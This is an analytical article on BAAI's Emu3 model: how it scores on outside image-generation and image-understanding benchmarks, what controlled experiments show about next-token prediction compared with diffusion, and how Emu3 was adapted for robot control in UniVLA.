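Much of the remaining gap comes from pictures that contain text, such as posters, tables and tickets. With rewritten prompts, Emu3 scored 41.5 on these and SD3 Medium scored 70.9. Yue and colleagues also found that Emu3's lettering was poor. Emu3 was also 17 points behind SD3 Medium on science prompts.

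The results for Janus-Pro suggest that next-token prediction doesn't fully explain Emu3's low scores. Janus-Pro also generates images token by token, but with rewritten prompts it beat Emu3 by 8 points on WISE and by 10 on T2I-ReasonBench. On WISE it also scored slightly higher than SD3 Medium.

Emu3 was relatively strong on R2I-Bench's numerical prompts, where it scored 61, the highest of any open model and well above SD3 Medium's 50. This is surprising, because SD3 had counted objects far better than Emu3 on GenEval (0.72 against 0.34). R2I-Bench gives partial credit for matching the prompt and for image quality, whereas GenEval gives zero to a picture with one object too many. Emu3 also scored 41 on prompts about cause and effect, against SD3 Medium's 18, but only 9 on mathematical prompts. Given the prompt "a cat-like bed", Emu3 and most of the other models drew a cat and a bed.

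#### Diagrams

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MMMG*, set a harder task: drawing educational diagrams from short instructions, for instance to illustrate the structure of a neuron and how a signal travels along it. Each of the 4,456 prompts comes with a list of the things the diagram should show and the relations between them. OpenAI's o3 checks which of these appear in the picture, and the score is

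score = R · (1 − d)

where d is the distance between the list and what o3 found, from 0 to 1, and R measures readability. R is 1 if the picture has at most 70 separate regions and falls steadily to 0 at 160, which penalises clutter. A diagram that is half right (d = 0.5) and has 115 regions (R = 0.5) scores 0.25.

Luo and colleagues tested 16 image generators, including Emu3 and SDXL. GPT-4o came first with about half of the possible points. HiDream-I1-Full, a diffusion model, came second with about a quarter, so Emu3 scored no higher.

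### Interpretation and ordinary prompts

*MME-Unify* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Emu3 on both interpretation and generation. The interpretation questions came from existing benchmarks and were each given four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Single images | Several images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 32.5% | 34.8% | 25.7% |
| Emu3 | 45.8% | 30.5% | 23.3% |
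| SliME-7B | 58.5% | 43.5% | 36.0% |
| Janus-Pro | 59.6% | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.1% | 53.5% | 57.1% |

Emu3's results on questions with several images or video are a poor measure of its abilities, because models that accept only one image received just the first image or frame, and BAAI's code for Emu3-Chat requires exactly one image per question.

The single-image result is more informative. SliME-7B, which uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna-7B), beat Emu3 by almost 13 points. With 1,200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. BAAI's own tests had shown Emu3 roughly level with LLaVA-1.6, and this result casts doubt on the idea that Emu3 generally matches models with separate image encoders. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they compare Emu3 with different models on different mixes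 of questions. Xie and colleagues also extracted answers with fixed rules, which could penalise a model that words its answers unusually.

Xie and colleagues attribute Emu3's weaker results to its use of a single tokenizer for both generation and interpretation. Janus-Pro, which did much better, uses a separate encoder for each. The single tokenizer may well be part of the reason, but Janus-Pro also started from a pretrained language model. BAAI trained Emu3's weights from scratch and took only the design from Llama, although Xie and colleagues' table lists a Llama model as its basis. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of weaker language training.

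The results for image generation are closer to BAAI's own. On 200 prompts that describe pictures directly, Emu3 scored 49.1, a little below DALL-E 3 (51.4) and well above Janus-Pro (35.3). Of the unified models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher. But the score doesn't separate models very well, since the much older DALL-E 2 got 50.6. In one example, Xie and colleagues found that Emu3 followed a long prompt about a man at a rally more closely than most other open models, which missed details such as the number on his shirt.

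Emu3 scored 13.8 out of 100 overall on MME-Unify, mostly because a model gets zero for every task it doesn't support. For the released Emu3 models, these tasks included image editing and all video generation.

### Video and physics

Xie and colleagues could not test Emu3's video generation because BAAI had not released the weights for it as of April 2025. BAAI states in the preprint that Emu3 can simulate some aspects of environments, people and animals in the physical world, but supports this only with example clips that it selected. VBench doesn't directly test whether events obey physical laws, so a video of a ball rolling smoothly uphill can still score well for smooth motion.

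Outside tests of physics cover only still images. One prompt in T2I-ReasonBench is "A trampoline with an iron ball on it", and the picture should show the surface sagging under the weight. Emu3 scored 40.1 on the benchmark's science prompts, 11 points below SD3 Medium. On WISE's physics prompts, it scored 0.45, the same as SDXL and just below SD3 Medium's 0.47. Neither result shows an advantage from training on video, but tests with still images don't measure whether a model predicts motion correctly.

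### Does interpretation help generation?

One hope for unified models is that learning to interpret images also improves their image generation. In *GIR-Bench* (2025), unified models did better than pure image generators on prompts that require reasoning. Its developers credit joint training, but the models also differ in their data, size and language models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of joint training.

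Bagel allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can generate an image either immediately or after reasoning about the prompt in text. Reasoning first raised its WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70, close to the 0.73 it scored when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. Bagel's language abilities can evidently improve its images, although it generates them by diffusion and uses next-token prediction only for text.

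Emu3 shows no comparable benefit. Niu and colleagues conclude that most open unified models fail to use their understanding to make better pictures, and Emu3's low score on the original prompts is consistent with that. Emu3 was also released as two separate versions, one for understanding images and one for generating them. It could not attempt any of the five MME-Unify tasks that require both skills at once, such as adding a line to a geometry diagram and then solving the problem.

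## Experiments comparing next-token prediction with diffusion

Emu3 and SDXL differ in size, training data, captions and how they process prompts, so ranking them provides only weak evidence about whether next-token prediction or diffusion works better. SDXL has 3.4 billion parameters, with 2.6 billion in its image network and 0.8 billion in its text encoders, which is less than half as many as Emu3 has.

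Any of these differences can outweigh the choice of method. Zhou and colleagues point out in *Transfusion* that synthetic captions raised the GenEval score of a small version of SD3 from 0.433 to 0.498. How a model represents images can matter even more. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated all images by diffusion but varied the network that turns images into vectors. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge, models with SigLIP 2 scored three to four times as high as models with the image compressors of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1.

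A matched experiment has to give both models the same images and captions, computing power, number of parameters, vision tokenizer and way of processing the prompt. The tokenizer is the hardest to match because ordinary next-token prediction needs discrete tokens and standard diffusion needs continuous values, so at least the rounding step has to differ. Researchers can keep the rest of the tokenizer identical, or they can compare next-token prediction with discrete diffusion, which works on the same tokens.

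### What BAAI has reported

The *Emu3* preprint compares finished models and doesn't report an experiment that trains next-token and diffusion models under equal conditions. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, an interview about the *Nature* paper, Huang says that a purely autoregressive model reached the level of flagship systems in both generation and interpretation. He also says that the later Emu3.5 began to predict physical dynamics as its parameters, data and computing power grew, and he concludes that scaling laws apply beyond language. He gives no fitted scaling law and no results from a matched experiment. The detailed evidence on how the two methods compare comes from other groups.

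### Transfusion against Chameleon-style training

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues ran the best-known matched experiment. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters, on equal amounts of text and image data. One set of models generated images by diffusion, as Transfusion does, and the other predicted image tokens, as Chameleon does. The networks that compressed the images had the same architecture and were trained on the same data with the same computing power. They differed only in the quantisation step and its loss.

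The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. The largest runs had 7 billion parameters and 0.5 trillion tokens, so each took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. These are their results:

| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon-style | Compute Transfusion needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image realism (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
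| Match between image and prompt (CLIP) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |
| Image captions (CIDEr, higher is better) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Text questions (accuracy) | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60% |

The hybrid did better on every measure, but by very different margins. It needed about 34 times less compute to match the token-based model's FID, but only about three times less to match its CLIP score. FID is a poor guide to what people prefer, so the factor of 34 is not a general measure of how much extra compute tokens require. On logarithmic scales, the two methods' trend lines were nearly parallel, so within the tested range extra compute improved both at similar rates and did not close the gap.

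#### Was diffusion the cause?

Besides the loss, the two sets of models differed in how many sequence positions an image took up. Transfusion used 256, while the published dimensions imply 1,024 for the Chameleon-style models. If both were trained on the same number of positions, Transfusion would have seen about four times as many images. That probably explains little of the FID gap, because a 0.76-billion-parameter Transfusion model scored almost the same with 1,024 positions per image (21.0) as with 256 (20.3).

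Attention is a more serious complication, because Transfusion lets every patch of an image attend to every other patch, while a Chameleon-style model lets each patch attend only to earlier ones. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same restriction to a 0.76-billion-parameter Transfusion model, its FID rose from 20.3 to 61.3. Much of Transfusion's advantage may therefore come from processing the whole image at once, which a discrete diffusion model could also do.

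The Chameleon recipe also includes a lower learning rate and extra normalisation layers, which keep training stable but reduce efficiency. Among 0.76-billion-parameter models, an ordinary text model had a perplexity of 10.1 on web text. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) Adding images by diffusion raised this to 10.4. The stability changes alone raised it from 10.1 to 11.0, and learning to predict image tokens raised it further to 11.8. The stability changes therefore caused about half of the total increase. But preliminary runs without them became unstable, so this half may also be a drawback of the token-based approach. BAAI also encountered instability, and to reduce it randomly set a tenth of certain values to zero during training.

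### Fluid: which tokens, and in what order?

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid*, separated two choices that the Transfusion experiment had mixed together. They compared discrete with continuous tokens, and row-by-row generation with generation in random order. They trained all four combinations at sizes from 150 million to 3 billion parameters on captioned web images. All four used the same frozen text encoder and represented a 256×256 image as 256 tokens.

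A continuous token has no fixed list of possible values, so the model cannot give each one a probability. Fan and colleagues added a small diffusion network that generates the 16 numbers of each token. The transformer still builds the image from existing tokens, and diffusion only generates the next ones. In the random-order models, the transformer learns to restore masked tokens anywhere in the image and can restore several in one step.

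Continuous tokens gave better-looking images, and their FID improved faster with model size. Generating tokens in random order mainly improved GenEval scores, especially for prompts with several objects. If the prompt asks for three apples, a row-by-row model may draw the first two so large that no room remains for the third, and it cannot redraw them. A random-order model can place parts of all three early.

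The models that combined discrete tokens with row-by-row order, as Emu3 does, stopped improving on both FID and GenEval at about 1 billion parameters, even though their loss on new images kept falling. A steadily falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee better images, which weakens any argument that next-token prediction must succeed with images because its loss scales as predictably as it does in language. The best combination, random order with continuous tokens, kept improving up to 3 billion parameters, and a 10.5-billion-parameter version reached an FID of 6.16 and a GenEval score of 0.69.

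The comparison between the two kinds of model with discrete tokens comes closest to isolating the training method. Both used the same tokenizer, and the random-order model, which is very similar to discrete diffusion, scored higher on GenEval. But the random-order models could also use attention in both directions, so the training method wasn't the only difference. The comparison between token types isn't perfectly controlled either, because the discrete and continuous tokenizers came from different projects.

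### A three-way comparison from 2026

*Multimodal Flow* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs with the same data, training schedule and number of trainable parameters. The first, the paper's own model, generates both text and images with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns the direction from noise to data. The second is a hybrid like Transfusion. The third predicts discrete tokens for both text and images, like Chameleon and Emu3.

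| Design | GenEval | GQA | VQAv2 | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching for both | 0.71 | 55.6 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| Text tokens, diffused images | 0.67 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| Discrete tokens for both | 0.37 | 45.8 | 56.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 |

The fully token-based design was far behind in image generation, which agrees with Transfusion's result. Results for image understanding were mixed, with the token-based model beating the hybrid on MMBench and SEED-Bench but losing on GQA and VQAv2. SEED-Bench questions are multiple-choice with four options, so the hybrid's score of 31.3 is not far above chance, and it may have struggled with the question format.

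Tao and colleagues' own design won on all five tests, and developers normally know best how to tune their own model. Both designs with continuous images also used features from SigLIP 2. A token-based model has to convert pixels into transformer input differently, so the comparison changes the image representation as well as the method. In a separate test, they found that semantic features like SigLIP 2's gave better images and captions than the compressed images that diffusion models normally use, so SigLIP 2 may account for some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.67.

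### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a model's loss falls as its developers spend more compute. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 text models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. For each amount of compute C, they found the model size with the lowest loss L, and then fitted

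L = a · C^α

For autoregressive models, a = 40.95 and α = −0.0618, so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 13% (10^(−0.0618) ≈ 0.87). For masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words, a = 57.87 and α = −0.0659.

At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the formula gives a loss of 2.378 for the autoregressive model and 2.783 for the diffusion model. The autoregressive model therefore gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability on average. To find what this difference costs, solve the autoregressive law for the compute at which its loss is also 2.783:

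C = (2.783 / 40.95)^(1 / −0.0618) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸

The diffusion model used about 12.7 times as much, close to the published figure of 12.8. Its exponent is slightly steeper, so it would eventually catch up if both laws held forever. But the curves cross at around 10³⁶ or 10³⁷ FLOPs, some sixteen orders of magnitude beyond the data, so the crossing has no practical meaning.

#### Images and text in one model

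Tong and colleagues found that, for models trained on both language and images, the best way to divide compute between model size and data differs between the two. For language, the ideal model size grows as C^0.47 and the ideal amount of data as C^0.53, where C is training compute. For images, the exponents are 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, a language model should be 3.0 times larger and train on 3.4 times as much data, while an image model should be 2.3 times larger and train on 4.3 times as much.

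A single network has only one size, so it cannot be ideal for both language and images. The right ratio of image data to text data is 14 times higher for a 100-billion-parameter model than for a 1-billion-parameter model. Tong and colleagues reduced the problem with a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only part of a much larger network. The data exponents were then 0.59 for language and 0.64 for images. The problem matters for Emu3 because it uses all of its weights for every token. But the image exponents come from diffusion and may not hold for predicting image tokens.

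*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) also fits separate scaling laws for the language loss and the multimodal loss, and finds that the language loss falls predictably across different mixtures of data. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), the developers replaced the images in some training runs with padding. The text loss followed almost the same law with images as with padding, with an exponent of 0.198 for both, and differed by at most 0.13% in direct comparisons. Training on images therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's language ability, and the higher perplexity of the Chameleon-style models probably comes from how they learned images.

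*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) supports another part of BAAI's argument. Models that process images and text together from the first layer performed about as well as models with a separate vision component, and slightly better when compute was low. This suggests that a system trained entirely from scratch does not need a separate image encoder to interpret images. The models produced only text, so the experiments did not test image generation.

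### Huang's case against diffusion

Huang Tiejun argues that diffusion is excellent for realistic pictures but limited in scope. In his view, the words of a novel form a network of characters, events and concepts far more complex than the interactions among pixels. He says in the Geopolitechs interview that diffusion methods cannot capture the deep logical connections between words or infer what will happen next. On this view, only the autoregressive approach suits every kind of data.

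Huang's own explanation of language models weakens this. He credits the transformer with finding relations between any two tokens in a text, such as two characters in *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Diffusion language models are usually transformers too, and unlike Emu3, they can also draw on later words when they fill in an earlier one.

The training loss gives a more exact answer. A masked diffusion model hides a random share t of the tokens and learns to restore them:

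loss = average over t of [(1/t) · sum over hidden tokens of −log p(token | visible tokens)]

As Wang and colleagues explain, this equals the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in a random order. Such a model learns relations between words in every direction. From "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", it learns to predict "broke" from "cup" and also "cup" from "broke", while an autoregressive model only has to learn the first of these. Learning all the orders is harder, which probably explains much of the extra compute.

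Diffusion language models also contradict the claim that diffusion cannot handle text. LLaDA, an early large example from 2025, has 8 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, newer open models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones at comparable accuracy, and commercial systems reportedly run up to 10 times as fast. In Tao and colleagues' matched comparison, the model that generated its answers from noise scored higher on all four interpretation tests than the hybrid that predicted them token by token. Those answers are mostly short, though, so they provide little evidence about whether diffusion could keep the plot of a novel consistent.

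#### How much more does it cost?

A weaker version of Huang's argument, that diffusion learns language less efficiently, has good support. A widely cited earlier study found that it needed about 16 times as much training compute. Wang and colleagues show how far that number depends on the design and on how it is scored:

| Diffusion language model | Training compute relative to an autoregressive model |
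|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with an upper bound on the loss | 17.8× |
| The same models, scored with the exact loss | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3× |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0× |

The first reduction comes from scoring the same models differently. The exact score follows the order in which the models generate text, while the usual score averages over random orders that they never use for generation. The block models generate one block after another from left to right and restore the tokens within each block in parallel. They also use a network design that needs less compute and processes finished and masked text separately.

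The method needs less computation as the blocks shrink, and with blocks of one token it would be next-token prediction. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, so the most efficient of them get part of their efficiency from the left-to-right order that Huang defends. BAAI later borrowed from diffusion in turn, training Emu3.5 to restore image tokens in parallel.

A developer whose model answers billions of requests might also accept three times the training compute in exchange for faster generation. Wang and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. The gap persisted in a check at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, but the largest Transfusion runs used about 200 times as much compute as the largest fitted runs.

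#### When data runs short

All of these comparisons assume plenty of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) tested both methods when developers have to repeat the same data many times. With 100 million unique tokens, training on repeated data reduced the loss by 67% for diffusion models and by 48% for autoregressive ones. Diffusion needed considerably more compute and more passes through the data to achieve this.

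A likely reason is that masking hides different words on each pass, so the prediction task changes even when the sentence is repeated. An autoregressive model trains on the same predictions every time and starts to memorise them.

This is awkward for Huang, who says in the same interview that language data has reached its limit. If so, learning more from each sentence becomes more valuable, which favours diffusion. He proposes adding images, video and scientific measurements, which would postpone the shortage. This experiment doesn't show whether diffusion has the same advantage when image data runs short.

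### The case against left-to-right order

Critics of Emu3's approach object that a picture has no natural first token. The BAAI researchers who built the first Emu model shared this doubt. In principle, a model can predict an image's tokens in any order, just as a caption can come before or after its image, because each order is a different way of factoring the same joint probability.

Real models are imperfect, however, and some orders are harder to learn than others. A model that draws the top of a tree before its trunk has to fix the trunk's position before drawing it. Fluid's GenEval results show that the order can matter in practice.

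But most of the difficulty can disappear when the image representation better suits the order of the patches. Zhou and colleagues found that restricting Transfusion's attention to earlier patches made its images much worse when a linear layer connected the patches to the transformer. When they used a U-Net instead, which mixes information from across the picture, the restriction barely changed FID (16.8 with it, 16.7 without).

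*Towards Sequence Modeling Alignment between Tokenizer and Autoregressive Model* (2025) takes this further with AliTok, a tokenizer trained to make each token depend on earlier ones, to suit an autoregressive model. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, a standard next-token model with 318 million parameters reached an FID of 1.38, which its developers describe as the first win for a standard autoregressive model over the best diffusion models. A larger version generated a picture in less than a tenth of the time that the diffusion model LightningDiT needed. These results show that left-to-right order need not produce worse pictures, but ImageNet models draw from a class label such as "goldfish", so they don't show that the approach would win with long prompts.

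#### Do errors accumulate?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, holds that autoregressive generation has a basic mathematical flaw, according to 机器之心's *LeCun证明了：规模从未起作用，下一token路线效率低* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The best-known argument of this kind concerns accumulating errors. If each token has a probability e of taking the output irreversibly off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is

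(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and the 4,096 tokens of a 512×512 picture, that chance is only 1.7%, so the formula implies that Emu3 should almost never produce a good picture. But Emu3 scored 0.98 on GenEval's single-object prompts. For the formula to give 98%, e would have to be about 5 in a million, even though BAAI's published code picks each token at random from as many as 2,048 candidates.

The formula fails because it treats every error as permanent and independent of the others. A slightly odd patch of grass doesn't ruin a landscape, and the model can adapt the next patches to it. Some errors do persist, because Emu3 cannot erase an extra head it has already drawn, whereas a diffusion model could.

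The matched experiments score finished images and don't measure how errors build up during generation. This buildup is probably worst when Emu3 extends a video. Although LeCun has criticized next-token prediction, he was an adviser on *Beyond Language Modeling*, whose models use it for text and generate images by diffusion.

### What the experiments leave open

Transfusion, Fluid and Multimodal Flow all found that discrete tokens in row-by-row order were the weakest option for generating images. Their agreement is substantial evidence because the designs, data and measures differed, though each team was promoting an alternative. They disagree about the cause. Fluid did well with autoregressive generation after changing the tokens and the order, so the evidence is stronger against Emu3's combination of discrete tokens and row-by-row order than against autoregressive generation in general.

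None of the three experiments used Emu3's recipe for the token-based baseline. Tao and colleagues' token-based model scored 0.37 on GenEval, while Emu3 scored 0.54 with the same kind of short prompts. In the Transfusion experiment, the 7-billion-parameter token-based model had an FID of 29.6, while Emu3's was 12.8. The scores aren't directly comparable because the models differ in data, training and resolution, but they suggest that a carefully trained token-based model can do better than these baselines.

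The matched comparisons do not include video. BAAI's argument could be strongest there, because frames have a natural order in time, but video is also where Emu3's long sequences require the most compute. A convincing test would train a next-token model and a diffusion model on the same clips and measure the compute used for both training and generation.

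## Tests on robot control

To control a robot, a model has to produce precise movements, and each movement changes what the cameras record next. If Emu3's method also works on robots, that would support BAAI's claim that the method is general, with a kind of evidence that image benchmarks can't provide.

The most detailed test is in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (2025), where Wang, Li and colleagues turned Emu3 into a robot controller called UniVLA. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Several of the researchers worked at BAAI, including Emu3's project lead, Xinlong Wang. An unrelated robot model, described in *UniVLA* (2025), has the same name but uses separate image encoders. The robustness study *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers that model, so its findings don't apply to the Emu3-based one.

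### Turning movements into tokens

Seven numbers describe one movement of a robot arm: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an earlier open robot model, already rounds each number separately and predicts the results as tokens, as *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes. It takes in images through two pretrained encoders, while UniVLA also turns the images into tokens, so it can learn to predict images.

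Rounding every number separately is wasteful because arms move smoothly. Ten movements would take 70 tokens, most of them nearly the same as the ones before. UniVLA instead uses FAST, an action tokenizer that applies a discrete cosine transform to each of the seven dimensions:

c_k = sum over n from 0 to H−1 of a_n · cos(π(n + ½)k / H)

Here a_n is the value at step n, H is the number of steps, and c_k measures how strongly the movement varies at frequency k. If the arm moves right by 0.1 at each of ten steps, c₀ is 1.0 and the other nine values are zero. FAST rounds these values and encodes them with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, so simpler movements take fewer tokens.

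These tokens replace the last 1,024 entries of Emu3's text vocabulary. The transformer needs no new layers and still has 8.5 billion parameters.

### One control step

Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer". In UniVLA's setup for the CALVIN benchmark, a control step goes like this:

1. One camera takes a 200×200-pixel picture of the whole scene, and another on the wrist takes an 80×80 picture. Emu3's vision tokenizer turns them into 625 and 100 tokens.
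2. The software builds a sequence from the instruction, the previous pictures, the previous movements and the new pictures.
3. The transformer predicts action tokens one at a time until it produces an end-of-action marker.
4. FAST converts the tokens back into ten movements.
5. The arm carries them out, and the cameras record the result.

Including the previous pictures and movements raised UniVLA's CALVIN score from 4.26 to 4.61, but adding a second earlier observation reduced it to 4.43.

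### CALVIN and the *Nature* paper

*CALVIN* (2021) introduced a simulated tabletop where a robot arm follows instructions such as pushing a block or opening a drawer. It has 34 tasks and four environments, A to D. A test uses 1,000 chains of five tasks, and the score is the average number completed in a row, as *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) explains. This equals

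score = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

where p_k is the share of chains in which the robot completes at least the first k tasks. The maximum is 5. A robot that fails the second task gets 1 point for that chain, even if it could have done the other three.

In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang Tiejun says that the *Nature* paper describes a version of Emu3 adapted for robot control and that this version matched models designed for robotics on CALVIN, but he gives no score. *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”* (晋, 2026), a *Guangming Daily* article about the paper, presents robot control as a possible extension and also gives no score.

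UniVLA's results are consistent with Huang's statement, though the two tests may have used different training. Trained on data from all four environments, UniVLA scored 4.63 in environment D and completed all five tasks in 85% of chains, which implies about 97% success per task.

### UniVLA against robot models of its time

Wang and colleagues also used two other simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. SimplerEnv tests whether a model trained on recordings of a real robot can control a simulated copy of it. These are UniVLA's scores next to those of other models in the paper:

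| Model | CALVIN, trained on A–D | CALVIN, trained on A–C | LIBERO average | LIBERO long tasks | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | – | – | 76.5% | 53.7% | 1.0% |
| SpatialVLA | – | – | 78.1% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| π0-FAST | – | – | 85.5% | 60.2% | – |
| UP-VLA | 4.42 | 4.08 | – | – | – |
| RoboVLMs | 4.49 | 4.25 | – | – | 37.5% |
| UniVLA | 4.63 | 4.41 | 95.5% | 94.0% | 69.8% |

UniVLA's largest lead is on LIBERO's long tasks, where it beats π0-FAST by almost 34 points. The two models are much closer on the other three groups, and π0-FAST is slightly better when only the layout changes.

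UniVLA's lead over RoboVLMs on CALVIN is small, at 0.14, but probably real, because its score has a margin of error of about 0.06 with 1,000 chains. Test settings also affect the score. The project's code page, baaivision's *UniVLA* (2025), lists a score of 4.71 with five times as many inference steps.

On SimplerEnv, UniVLA had trouble with precision. In the task of stacking a green block on a yellow one, it grasped the green block in 96% of trials but finished the stack in only 33%.

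Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UniVLA separately for each benchmark, and the released versions of Emu3 cannot control a robot. The results in the table suggest that Emu3's design, once adapted, can perform as well as designs made for robotics. The developers also tested UniVLA on driving. It scored 81.7 on the NAVSIM benchmark using only a front camera, while systems with several cameras scored 83 to 84.

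### What learning from video contributed

Before teaching UniVLA to act, Wang and colleagues trained it as a world model that predicted future frames from an instruction and the current frame. They used about 622,000 videos, mostly of robots, with frames roughly a second apart. The loss covered only vision tokens, so this training required no record of the robot's movements.

To measure the effect, they compared several kinds of intermediate training on the same robot data and then taught every version to act in the same way:

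| Intermediate training | CALVIN | LIBERO average | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Predict actions | 0.52 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| Predict one picture from the instruction | 3.79 | 69.8% | 6.3% |
| Predict video without instructions | 3.59 | 78.9% | 17.7% |
| Predict video from the instruction | 4.61 | 94.2% | 64.6% |

Training on other robots' actions made the model worse, probably because each robot represents its movements differently. Training it to predict images helped a great deal. This is good evidence for representing images and actions in one sequence, because a model like OpenVLA, which outputs no images, cannot learn from video in this way.

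UniVLA started from the weights of Emu3's first training stage, which covered text and still images. Those weights alone were a poor basis for control. The model trained from them scored 1.46, while RT-1, a much older robot model, scored 2.45. The score was still rising quickly when training ended, from 0.82 after 4,000 steps to 1.46 after 8,000, so short training may explain some of the gap.

UniVLA didn't strictly need the separate video stage. Without it, a version that learned to predict images and actions together during fine-tuning scored 4.42 on CALVIN and 88.7% on LIBERO. Huang says in the Geopolitechs interview that BAAI's approach, unlike some others, doesn't need additional video training. The CALVIN score makes this plausible, but only if the model still learns to predict images from the robot's own demonstrations.

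The video collection also included 22,966 clips from CALVIN and 3,386 from LIBERO, so part of the benefit may come from training on the same simulated scenes. This overlap also complicates a claim about data efficiency. UniVLA scored 3.19 after fine-tuning on 10% of CALVIN's demonstrations, against 2.52 for RoboVLMs, but its earlier training had included many more CALVIN videos.

### Diffusion from the same starting weights

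*Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) also started from Emu3's weights but replaced next-token prediction with discrete diffusion. Its model, UD-VLA, begins with masked tokens for both a future camera image and the robot's movements, then fills them in together over several steps. At each step, the model can use the partly finished image to predict every movement token.

They compared this with other ways of generating the same output:

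| Method | CALVIN | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 4.18 | 50 |
| Parallel decoding of a next-token model | 4.16 | 102 |
| Separate diffusion for image and movements | 4.35 | 144 |
| Joint diffusion | 4.64 | 219 |

In this test, where the robot generated an image of its goal before acting, joint diffusion was more than four times as fast as next-token prediction and scored 0.46 higher.

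However, UD-VLA did not clearly beat BAAI's version, UniVLA, which doesn't generate a picture when it acts. On CALVIN, UD-VLA scored 4.64, and UniVLA scored 4.63 when it could use earlier observations. Chen and colleagues' main table instead lists UniVLA's score without earlier observations, 4.26, to make the comparison fair, since UD-VLA doesn't use them either.

UD-VLA also scored lower than UniVLA on the other benchmarks, LIBERO (92.7% against 95.5%) and SimplerEnv (62.5% against 69.8%). Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that it surpasses UniVLA on SimplerEnv, and their tables for these two benchmarks omit UniVLA. The SimplerEnv difference could be due to chance, since the scores appear to come from 24 trials per task, or 96 in all. So diffusion was much faster, but neither method was consistently more successful.

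Discrete action tokens don't seem to be a major handicap in themselves. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) also tested them on CALVIN and found that they performed about as well as continuous movements when the model predicted several movements at once.

### Robot models in 2026

Newer models have overtaken UniVLA on LIBERO, where scores are now close to the maximum. *ForeAct3D* (2026) reports 98.3%, although its CALVIN score was only 3.73. Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder simulated tests. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* sets records with 57.6% on RoboCasa365 and an average score of 20.07 on RoboDojo, where the previous best was 13.07. A high score on LIBERO or CALVIN is therefore weak evidence that a robot can handle a wider range of tasks.

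Learning control by predicting video has become common. In September 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) ranked first on another benchmark, RoboLab-120, with a 7-billion-parameter model previously trained mainly on video. Many developers also drop video prediction when the robot acts, as BAAI did with UniVLA. According to *La-JEPA* (2026), the reason is that generating future frames is slow. *SelfWAM* (2026) describes several such models and others that still generate future frames while acting.

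This supports the training idea behind UniVLA more than next-token prediction, because diffusion models can also learn to predict video. BAAI has continued to work on both next-token prediction and alternatives to it. It says that *Emu3.5* can generate manipulation sequences in varied scenes, while RoboBrain Orca predicts the next state of the world instead of the next token (钟, 2026, *智源悟界RoboBrain Orca发布*).

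### What simulation leaves out

Real robot tests are hard to repeat exactly because lighting, wear and the position of objects all change. For this reason, *VLABench* (2025) calls simulation a fair and practical alternative. A simulator can give every model the same 1,000 chains of tasks, which would take weeks on a physical arm. It can show whether a model follows instructions, chooses sensible movements and recovers from small errors, but it is less informative about how the model would perform outside the laboratory.

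The three benchmark scores don't reflect UniVLA's speed, because a simulator can pause while the model computes, whereas real objects keep moving. At the 50 tokens per second that Chen and colleagues measured, a set of movements that takes 30 tokens would need 0.6 seconds, and predicting one 200×200 camera image would need more than 12 seconds. UniVLA would therefore be unusable on most real tasks if it predicted an image before each action.

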